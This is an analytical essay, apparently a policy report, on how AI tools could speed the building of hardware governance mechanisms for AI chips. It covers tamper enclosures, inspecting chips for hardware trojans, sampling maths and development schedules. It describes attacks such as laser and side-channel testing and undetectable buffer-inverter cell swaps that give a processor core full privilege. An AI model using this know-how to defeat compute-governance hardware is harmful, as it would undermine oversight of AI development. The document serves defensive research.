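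A finished chip also has analogue sensors, such as voltage monitors, whose real behaviour engineers can test only in silicon. In *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes testing both engineering samples and production chips. It exposed the silicon with chemical etching and precision milling, located important components from the faint light they emit, and tested them with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements.

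OpenTitan's *Penetration Testing Framework* runs on FPGAs and finished chips, so other laboratories can repeat and extend such tests. AI could help them write test programs, analyse traces and choose the next experiment, but they would still need the sample, the laser and enough time to record the traces.

Results from one chip also don't necessarily transfer to another. A governance mechanism might put circuits like Earl Grey's inside a large AI processor with a different manufacturing process, power supply and clock. The processor's maker would then have to repeat the laboratory tests on it, even if the RTL were identical.

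## What can AI do about physical tampering and altered chips?

An owner who can't extract a chip's keys by measuring its power use can still open the chip and change it. Someone in the supply chain can change it before the owner receives it. Today's AI tools do little to stop tampering by the owner, because the main defence is a sealed enclosure, which depends on materials, sensors and cooling. They could help more with detecting chips altered in the supply chain, because inspectors use software to compare microscope images of a chip with its design. A 2026 method improved this comparison without a trained model, but it also showed that some circuits with opposite functions look identical in the images.

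### Why correct code is not enough

If engineers prove that the licence block is correct and the owner then cuts the wire carrying its stop signal, the proofs are still valid for the design, but the chip no longer matches that design.

An owner may also keep a chip for years while the tools for attacking it improve. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that prices are falling for scanning electron microscopes, which can show a chip's structure, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip.

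*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' hardware security. It also cites many flaws in confidential-computing hardware, which is meant to protect data even from a computer's operator.

### Sealing the chip

Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. The simplest are only tamper-evident. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, perhaps starting with the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they would probably struggle to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips.

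A tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases the chip's keys when it detects an attack, needs several kinds of sensor. A thin conductor runs back and forth through its walls, and a circuit measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages or rapid temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

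Erasing the keys may not be enough to enforce a limit on computation, because an owner who doesn't need signed reports could keep using the chip. The enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently. Large capacitors could do this by applying a damaging voltage to it, and they would work with existing chips. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, would be very effective, but the chipmaker has to build them in. A more experimental option is nanothermite, which releases intense heat when ignited.

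Another design needs no battery. It derives a key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so breaking the enclosure destroys the key. Losing the key disables the chip only if the key unlocks something the chip needs, such as its firmware. But if one employee leaked the unlocked firmware, owners could defeat this protection on every chip.

Strong enclosures already exist for small security devices. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no public break of these four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The makers publish little about how their protection works, which would be a problem for a rival government that had to rely on it.

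### Heat, repairs and false alarms

According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. A single NVIDIA B200 GPU, by contrast, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooler, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, heat must cross the wall some other way. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, the liquid inside could stay in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

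Repairs are another difficulty, because technicians normally open servers to replace failed parts. If 5% of chips fail each year, an enclosure around one chip has a 95% chance of lasting the year without a failure, but an enclosure around a rack of 72 chips has only about a 2.5% chance (0.95<sup>72</sup>). The operator could install spare chips at the start and leave the failed ones inside. This is easier in racks like NVIDIA's NVL72, where chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

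False alarms also add up. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm per century, the operator would have about two a week, and each alarm might destroy a working chip. Machine learning could perhaps help distinguish an attack from ordinary heating or vibration. But an owner could practise attacks on spare enclosures, so designers would have to test the detector against people trying to fool it.

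### Adding the mechanism later or building it in

FlexHEG's guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and applies the rules, could be part of a new chip or a separate device added to an existing chip. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for a separate device is the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre.

| | Retrofitted device | Integrated circuit |
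|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Can work with them | New chips only |
| Help from the chip maker | Less | A great deal |
| Ways round it | Disconnect the device, or fake the signals it receives | Alter circuits inside the chip |
| Supply chain | Smugglers could divert chips before anyone adds the device | Harder to leave out, because the same masks print both parts |
| Outside audit | Easier, because the device is small and separate | Harder, unless the maker puts the mechanism in its own block and publishes that block |

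The integrated version is more secure against an owner who opens the machine, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that one retrofitted version, by contrast, could probably be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing.

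Baker and colleagues favour separate devices partly because the designers of such devices can put security first, while an AI chip's designers also have to compete on speed. Where inspectors can visit, a retrofitted device in a tamper-evident enclosure therefore seems the better place to start. AI tools can check the circuits and firmware of a separate device or an AI chip, but both still need a physical barrier.

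### Six hardware problems

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. AI design tools partly address four of them and barely help with the other two.

| Problem | Help from AI design tools | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed record of past security features | In part: they find and repair some flaws before manufacture | Attackers still have to try the finished chips before anyone knows whether the record has improved |
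| Weak security practices | In part: they make internal reviews cheaper | Companies must still invite outside experts and give security functions their own dedicated hardware |
| Untrusted suppliers | In part: they can check a disclosed design | Someone must disclose the design and show that the chips match it |
| Flaws that are permanent after manufacture | In part: fewer flaws should reach the factory | Those that do are as permanent as before |
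| Trade-offs between performance and security | Hardly: faster repairs may delay a release less | The maker must still accept a slower or more expensive chip |
| Untrusted surroundings | Hardly: secure code resists digital attacks only | The owner still has physical access |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an NVIDIA H100 GPU and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, unless dedicated circuits did the encryption. Replacing flawed chips could also be very expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, so even a modest improvement in finding permanent flaws before tape-out could be valuable.

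### Comparing a chip with its design

The checks described earlier connect the source code to the layout file, but the factory might make something else. To find out, inspectors can compare a finished chip with the file:

1. They choose chips at random, because the process destroys each one.
2. They grind or etch away material until the layer they want is visible, then photograph it with a scanning electron microscope.
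3. Software joins the images and aligns them with the layout.
4. Software checks every standard cell against the expected picture. Standard cells are small, ready-made circuits, such as a logic gate or a storage bit, from which design tools build most of a chip's logic.
5. People examine the mismatches.

X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, but the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator.

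Puschner and colleagues tested automatic matching in 2023 on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team altered the designs but not the chips, and the other had to find where the two differed. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that it found every added cell. It also found every replaced cell on the three older chips, with a few dozen false alarms that people could quickly rule out. The three changes it missed were among six very small ones on the 28-nanometre chip.

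According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers expected that machine learning could probably catch the missed changes. But in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a fixed procedure instead of a trained model. They looked at vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. Their software then flagged any cell that matched another type's pattern better than its own.

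This method missed none of the changes in the original test and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It gave more on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. A fixed method has an advantage when the parties are rivals, because each side can follow exactly why the method flagged a cell.

An AI chip would be much harder to inspect than the chips in the 2023 study. That study took thousands of images to cover about two square millimetres, according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*. The largest AI chips cover around 800 square millimetres and have much smaller features. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only critical parts, such as the security module and the memory that holds the first boot program. But inspectors would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip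 uses the module, because it could be a decoy.

### Opposite circuits that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues also compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, scoring each pair by the share of vias that matched. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs scored 1, meaning all their vias matched, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65.

Most of the closest matches had opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes on its input unchanged, while an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An attacker who could edit the layout file on its way to the factory might swap one for the other without moving any wires.

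Dorschel and colleagues prepared altered layouts of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan. Two swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the core treat all software as fully privileged, so software could bypass secure boot or read protected keys. They did not manufacture these chips, but they concluded from images of the same cells that inspectors using such images would miss the changes.

Some microscope techniques could still catch such swaps by revealing differences in the silicon that ordinary images don't show, although using them across a whole chip would be expensive. A simple functional test would also expose this attack, because ordinary software could reach protected memory. An attack activated by a secret trigger would be harder to find by testing, but it would require altering more cells.

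The best remedy may be to avoid the problem during design. Engineers can list the lookalike pairs in a cell library and set their design tools not to use them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on chip size or speed. Ordinary design software can do this without any added AI.

Designers can also try to leave no room on the chip for an attacker to add circuits. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert malicious circuits. Even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. Similar exercises could test AI layout tools, with the attackers' success as a clear measure of the defence.

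### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share p of a large batch of chips is altered and inspectors choose n at random. Each chosen chip has a probability 1 − p of being unaltered, so the chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Share altered | 30 chips | 100 chips | 300 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
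| 1% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip in their sample, inspectors need to sample about 3/p chips, where p is the fraction altered. That is 300 chips if 1% are altered and 3,000 if 0.1% are. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, those samples would cost $9 million and $90 million before any laboratory work.

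If someone alters the mask, every chip printed with it has the change, so p is 1 and a single chip is enough. Inspectors need large samples when only some chips are altered, for instance because the factory used a second set of masks for part of the order. They can't detect what owners do to their chips later by sampling at the factory, so they would also have to sample chips in data centres or rely on enclosures.

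The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only a share d, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − dp)<sup>n</sup>. If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors sample 300, a d of one half lowers the chance from 95% to 78%. Better image matching, with or without AI, can raise d. But d is 0 for a swap between cells that look identical in the images, so inspectors would miss it however many chips they sampled.

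Inspecting chips faster can also lower d. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, and removing them one by one is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could work on many copies at once and expose a different layer in each. If an alteration affects only one of 100 layers, inspecting 300 chips this way gives about as much protection as fully inspecting three.

### Testing by outside experts

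No calculation can show that an enclosure will resist every attack, so skilled people have to try to break it. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to do this. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it counted for 2024. Companies that paid outsiders for reports rarely offered more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw, and NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme at the time.

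AI chips especially need these tests because, according to O'Gara and colleagues, existing tamper protections have not been extensively tested on them. Researchers may struggle to run them without the chip maker's cooperation. Publishing the design would help. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that did 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because such designs are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes.

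It is unclear how much AI has shortened these tests. AI can speed up the analysis, as SCA-GPT did with leakage measurements, and an agent could search an open design for promising places to attack. But experts still have to get hold of the device, open it without setting off its sensors and repeat attacks that fail. If analysis takes two weeks of a ten-week test, an AI that finished it instantly would still leave eight weeks.

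AI may help more by preparing the device for expert testers. Baker and colleagues recommend testing by world-class attackers after pilot projects but before mass production, partly because those experts have little time. If AI tools have already removed the simpler flaws from the firmware and circuits, the experts can spend that time on the enclosure and the chip itself.

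## How much sooner could a hardened mechanism be ready?

AI can speed up writing and checking a governance mechanism, but factories, test laboratories and certifiers still need about as long as before. In the invented schedules below, strong AI help cuts a four-year chip programme by about a third and a two-year firmware programme by almost half. Measured gains in software have been smaller than the gains used in those schedules, and having to fabricate a chip again could cancel most of the time saved on it.

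Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware governance mechanisms are practical only while a few countries control advanced chip manufacturing, and that developing and deploying them could take about as long as that control lasts. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 so that it could go into the data centres companies are building this decade. It was still a proposal in December 2026, so any version that needs a new chip will miss the 2027 target.

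### What the published estimates measure

Published estimates run from months to 12 years, largely because they cover different things. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development and assumes that leading chip firms do the work. Ansari repeats that figure and adds four years for the mechanism to spread. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the independent forecaster's blog Forecasting AI Futures, estimates how soon wide deployment would be feasible with substantial funding and help from chip makers.

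| Type of mechanism | Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | Forecasting AI Futures | Months | Basic checks on existing chips, without strong security |
| Firmware or retrofitted device | Petrie and Aarne | 2–4 years | Start of a $10–100 million project to deployment, if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted, tamper-evident | Forecasting AI Futures | 3–8 years | Development and wide deployment, with inspections |
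| Built into the chip | CNAS | 1.5–4 years | Development only |
| Built into the chip | Ansari | 5.5–8 years | CNAS's estimate plus four years of deployment |
| Built into the chip | Petrie and Aarne | 3.7–7.9 years | Start of the chip maker's work until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI |
| Built into the chip, tamper-proof | Forecasting AI Futures | 6–12 years | Development and replacement of chips in major data centres |

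Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7–7.9 years combines one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, a range they call rough, with 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones. The second range is based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, which showed total NVIDIA computing power growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would fall to about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. Slower growth would lengthen this second period, and AI verification tools can't shorten it.

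These estimates are less independent than the table suggests. Aarne was an author of both the CNAS report and the flexHEG report, Ansari took his figures from CNAS, and the blog Forecasting AI Futures started from both reports. The blog also reads a table in the CNAS report as giving four to eight years for full tamper-proofing, whereas the report's summary gives 18 months to four years for hardware security that includes it. The estimates therefore come from one small group of expert guesses, and nobody has yet built such a chip to test them.

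The fastest option would reuse what chips already contain. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, and a licence could set their maximum values. Ansari considers this the cheapest kind of metering but the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Even a firmware-only version would need the chip maker's signature.

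Petrie and Aarne also estimate the labour an outside team would need to build a flexHEG. Their figures for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the workload records and basic automatic checks add up to 42 to 82 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Only 2 to 10 of those person-years are for the enclosure. The rest is mostly design, mathematics and software, where AI can help. But Petrie and Aarne allow one to three years for a deployable enclosure, and much of the other work can happen at the same time. If the enclosure is finished last, AI could save a lot of labour without making the device ready much sooner.

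### How much time verification takes, and how often chips work first time

Verification may take less of the schedule than the 60–70% cited earlier. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, puts it at roughly half of project time. Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, runs the survey with the Wilson Research Group.

Verification may take up a larger share of a project's labour than of its schedule. Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 edition, in which designers spent about half their time on verification. With 12 designers and 14 verification engineers at a project's peak, verification takes the equivalent of about 20 of the 26 people, or 77%. Much of it happens while others are still writing the design, so saving a month of an engineer's time doesn't necessarily shorten the project by a month.

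Despite all this work, the first chips from the factory are rarely good enough to sell. According to Siemens EDA, only 5% of those working on chips in 2026 reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version could go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, the study's author, as saying the rate was historically around 30%.

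The 2026 figure is about 16 of 320 participants. The fall since 2024 still looks too large to be chance, though many participants worked on processor and AI accelerator projects, which may be harder than average. Comparisons with the years before 2024 are weaker because Siemens EDA changed how it recruits participants. The decline in 2024 was especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud companies, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Some of those companies make AI chips, so a governance mechanism might have to go into chips designed by less experienced teams.

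### Two invented schedules

The effect of AI on a schedule depends on which stages it speeds up. If stage i normally takes t<sub>i</sub> months and AI makes it s<sub>i</sub> times as fast, the whole programme takes:

T = t<sub>1</sub>/s<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub>/s<sub>2</sub> + … + t<sub>n</sub>/s<sub>n</sub>

The table applies this to a new chip with a built-in governance mechanism and to a firmware mechanism for existing chips. All the durations and speed-ups are invented for illustration.

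| Stage | Speed-up | Chip, before | Chip, after | Firmware, before | Firmware, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Design | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Verification | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Layout | None | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| Fabrication | None | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Testing | None | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Certification | None | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| **Total months** | | **48** | **31.5** | **24** | **12.7** |

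AI shortens the chip programme by 34% and the firmware programme by 47%. The chip programme gains less because the stages that AI doesn't speed up take 20 of its 48 months, compared with 5 of the firmware programme's 24. Even if AI cut design and verification time to zero but left specification unchanged, the chip would still take 26 months and the firmware nine.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. If verification took half of the 48 months, as the survey might suggest, and the other stages shrank in proportion, the same speed-ups would cut the chip's schedule to 25.8 months. AI may also shorten layout, and halving that stage would save three months. Specification might not get faster if governments have to negotiate what the mechanism should count. Real projects also overlap their stages, so finishing one early saves time only if it was holding up the next one.

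### Why a second fabrication costs more than slow coding

The 48-month schedule assumes that the first chips work, but only 5% of the survey's chip participants reported that theirs did. If testing reveals a circuit flaw that firmware can't fix, the delay could add ten months: two for engineers to find and correct the flaw, five for the factory to make new chips and three for the laboratory to test them.

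Faster coding can't recover that much time. Design takes four months in the schedule with AI, so even instant design would save only that. Doubling the speed of verification again would save 1.75 months. A team with all the speed-ups in the table that needs one repeat finishes after 41.5 months, about the same as a team whose AI makes specification, design and verification only 1.3 times as fast but whose first chips work.

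This suggests using some of the saved time for more checking. If a repeat adds ten months, an extra month of verification saves time on average when it lowers the chance of a repeat by more than ten percentage points. For a governance chip, I would add the month for an even smaller reduction, because chips with a flaw that escapes all testing can stay in owners' hands for years.

It's less clear how many repeats AI could prevent. Mistakes in the logic are still a major cause, according to Siemens EDA, and assertion writers and bug finders look for these. But participants also reported problems with firmware, security, power, clocks and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail even though each block is correct and its formal properties pass, because the blocks interact in ways that nobody checked. For example,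 a power-saving mode in a governance chip might switch off the licence block while the computing circuits keep running, and proofs about the licence block alone would not reveal this.

A governance chip may also need another fabrication because it fails a physical attack test, even though its logic is right.

### What AI has done for chip projects so far

Chip engineers already use AI widely, but there is little evidence on how much time it saves them. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as well as language models. Participants most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging, but these are their own impressions and don't establish a fourfold speed-up or one of any other size.

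The same survey found that most projects were behind schedule and that fewer first chips worked. Widespread use of AI has not yet visibly improved the share of first chips that work, which matters most for the schedule. The survey doesn't show that AI made the chips worse, since the designs were changing at the same time.

Some individual tasks have sped up far more than fourfold. Philipp estimated that AI-written proofs reduced human effort 20- to 40-fold, although the estimate rests on one comparison. A fourfold speedup therefore seems plausible to me for verifying a small piece of firmware, but optimistic for a whole AI chip, where engineers must also wait for simulations and agree on what the failures mean.

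### More code, few extra releases

The best measurements of AI's effect on engineering output come from ordinary software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' activity changed.

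The effect was enormous for code and modest for finished products. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, the estimated output relative to no AI was:

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

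Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work and H the amount of human work that follows it. With equal weights, which I chose for illustration, output is:

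Y = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

If A and H are both 1, output, Y, is 1. Doubling A alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Doubling both A and H doubles output. This is an argument for a governance project to use part of the money it saves on coding to hire more reviewers and laboratory staff.

If the schedules use the 1.3 figure for releases instead of the invented speed-ups, the chip programme takes 41.5 months instead of 31.5, and the firmware programme takes 19.6 instead of 12.7. This comparison is rough, because a developer who publishes 30% more releases doesn't necessarily finish each one in 30% less time. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their numbers may not apply outside software, the field where AI is most advanced.

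I expect a well-run firmware project to beat 1.3. GitHub developers can respond to faster coding by starting more projects, while a governance team has one product to finish. Proof checkers can also take over some of the review that slows down ordinary software. But the team would need to review its specification much more strictly than most GitHub projects do, and faster proof writing doesn't speed up that review.

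### From the first chip to most chips

Faster design has a smaller effect on the date when most AI chips carry the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate a total of 3.7–7.9 years, including one to four years of design work. If AI cut the design work by 34%, as in the invented schedule, the total would fall to about 3.4–6.5 years, a saving of between four months and 1.4 years. Faster design helps firmware more because a signed update can go to existing chips as soon as it is ready, though it still relies on whatever protection those chips already have.

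How much time AI saves depends on the schedule for new chip designs. According to Forecasting AI Futures, NVIDIA introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, and a built-in mechanism has to be ready when the designers need it. Suppose they finalise a new design every 18 months. A mechanism that is ready in month 20 has to wait until month 36. If AI brings it forward to month 17, it can go into the month-18 design, so saving three months of development gets it into chips 18 months earlier. But bringing it forward from month 30 to month 20 changes nothing, because it still has to wait until month 36.

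The starting date could matter more than any of this. According to Forecasting AI Futures, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024, and progress since then appears to have stalled. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap would need $10–100 million. The blog's forecast has full effort beginning only after governments have drafted a policy, which adds about a year. The Chip Security Act's timetable for stronger mechanisms runs up to four years. A chip maker that waited two years for a clear requirement would lose more time than the 16.5 months that AI saves in the optimistic chip schedule.

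## Does the work need more than today's AI assistants?

The schedules in the previous section are based on AI tools that write code, check circuits and draft proofs, much like today's. Such tools seem to be enough for most of the digital work on a governance mechanism. Available models have already found real bugs in roots of trust, repaired circuits and written long proofs. But nobody has shown that any AI can make a chip resist attacks by a state's laboratory, and the main obstacles to doing so are physical.

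Stronger models would still be valuable for finding the last few bugs in code that nobody can change after manufacture.

### Three claims that need different evidence

One claim is that people can do this work without AI. The best evidence would be a device that people built without AI and that strong attackers failed to break. Software has fairly close examples in seL4 and the HACMS helicopter, but the evidence for hardware is weaker. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a flexHEG prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, and Forecasting AI Futures reports a successful demonstration that November. But the prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements, and Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a finished version could be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive.

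Another claim is that today's assistants speed the work up usefully. A proper test would have two similar teams harden the same mechanism, one with AI and one without, and then have outsiders attack both. The studies described so far all measured single tasks instead, and only a few estimated the time saved.

The strongest claim is that the work needs AI systems that don't exist yet. Supporting it would require finding a necessary task that today's models keep failing at, even with the right documents, good tools and many attempts, and that a reasonable number of human experts can't do instead. A project that stops for lack of money or a microscope isn't evidence for this claim.

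Government policy may matter more than the AI tools. Forecasting AI Futures estimates about a 50% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if it has to rely on commercial demand.

### Known mathematics and missing labour

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad and a co-author of the interim report, has made the clearest case that the digital part needs no breakthrough. In his talk *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), he argued that HACMS had shown that software without exploitable bugs is possible. He said that in software, a defender who does everything possible beats an attacker who does the same. The remaining work is labour, such as adding NVIDIA's drivers to seL4 and proving them correct, and he thought some of it "maybe can be automated already".

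HACMS supports a narrower conclusion than that, because its engineers proved only part of the software correct, and hackers can fail to break into a system that still has bugs. Dalrymple's point about labour doesn't depend on the broader conclusion. Suppose a driver has 100,000 lines. At seL4's rate of two person-years per 1,000 lines, proving it correct would take 200 person-years. If AI reduced the effort 20- to 40-fold, as Philipp estimated for his project, it would take 5 to 10. Philipp's agents mostly proved weaker properties than seL4's developers did, so the real saving would probably be smaller. Even so, AI could reduce a proof that nobody would pay for to the size of an ordinary engineering project.

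Dalrymple was less sure about physical attacks. Today's tools can help with four of flexHEG's six components: the secure processor, the interlock, the update process and the encrypted links between chips. The other two, the enclosure and the mechanism that disables the chip, depend on sensors and materials.

Dalrymple is optimistic about the enclosure because every volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance. Designers should therefore be able to list every way that information could leave the enclosure, and mask each one with electromagnetic or ultrasonic noise. But it is hard to know whether the list is complete. A proof assistant can check a proof against stated assumptions, but it can't discover a physical effect that nobody listed.

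One of his requirements would be hard to meet with today's tools. He wants a governing body to be able to change the rules on chips as often as every ten minutes to respond to emergencies. Aria's slowest lemma took 4.7 hours, so engineers could not count on having a new proof in time for every change. They would do better to prove the update mechanism correct in advance and restrict new rules to a simple language whose limits they had already verified.

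### Proofs for hardware as well as software

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. That goal is much wider than hardening chips, but secure chips are one part of the plan. A GPU would run only "proof-carrying code", after checking the attached proof that the code obeys the rules.

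In their division of labour, people write the specification with AI's help. AI writes the code and the proof, but it is not allowed to write the proof checker. The checker can be very small, and they mention one of 300 lines. This arrangement is close to how people already use AI with Rocq.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI was not yet strong enough for this work but expected it to be soon. They described proof writing as a search through possible strings of symbols. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, a proof of length 2n has 2<sup>2n</sup> candidates. Splitting the proof into two independent halves reduces this to 2<sup>n</sup> + 2<sup>n</sup>. With n = 20, the search shrinks from about a trillion candidates to about two million.

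Their forecast has held up well for the search itself, as Aria's results on Iris show. But people had already done most of the splitting for Aria, and a team with new governance firmware would probably still want an expert to plan the main argument.

For hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro listed unsolved problems instead of methods. One is to calculate how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical model. Another is to model tampering precisely enough to prove that a device detects every physically possible attack. None of the AI studies described earlier attempted either.

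They also argued that unproved systems are dangerous in principle. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This is true of a mathematical model of the computer, where either every reachable state of the licence block obeys a rule or some series of inputs breaks it. But a laser can flip a bit and put the physical chip into a state that the model treats as unreachable. A complete proof can therefore stop an attacker who can only send messages to the chip, but not necessarily one who has a laser.

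### From the model to the physical chip

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson bases a general objection on this gap. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, so any guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. His main example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain software failures during its landing on Mars, but could not use it to guarantee anything about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

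Dickson expects AI to help with proving much more than with modelling. Researchers have already spent millions of hours on physical and biological models, so he doubts that adding many AI systems as good as human experts would quickly solve the problem. He also says that confirming a machine is the one the proof describes would take intensive and continuous physical inspection.

That question applies fully to governance chips, for the reasons given in the section on tampering. The objection about modelling is weaker here, because a licence block requires a model of digital circuits, which engineers design to behave predictably. Dickson's hardest cases require a model of the human body, for example to predict whether a piece of DNA is harmful. A reader replied to Dickson's essay with a similar point, that some of the proposals he criticised concern much narrower guarantees, such as AI hardware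 that works only in a permitted region or that has a kill switch.

The Mars figures are also a poor guide to security because attackers, unlike accidents, look for the weakest point. Removing every software flaw could completely stop attackers who have only network access. But attackers with a good laboratory can switch to a physical method, so perfect software might help the defender very little.

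In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful and AI would be much better at mathematics. Dickson supports further work on verifying code. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Both critics therefore accept software verification, the part of the programme that matters most for governance firmware. They disagree with its supporters mainly about controlling AI systems in the wider world.

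Some physical weaknesses may call for a new design instead of stronger AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat an off-switch in firmware, and proposes one built directly into the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics, because an owner could extract a chip's location key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it would need much larger ones, including some against owners who try to imitate another GPU's fingerprint.

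These ideas would reduce the number of secrets or circuits that have to survive an attack, but they don't remove the need for physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues still list tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

### Weak AI and decisive tasks

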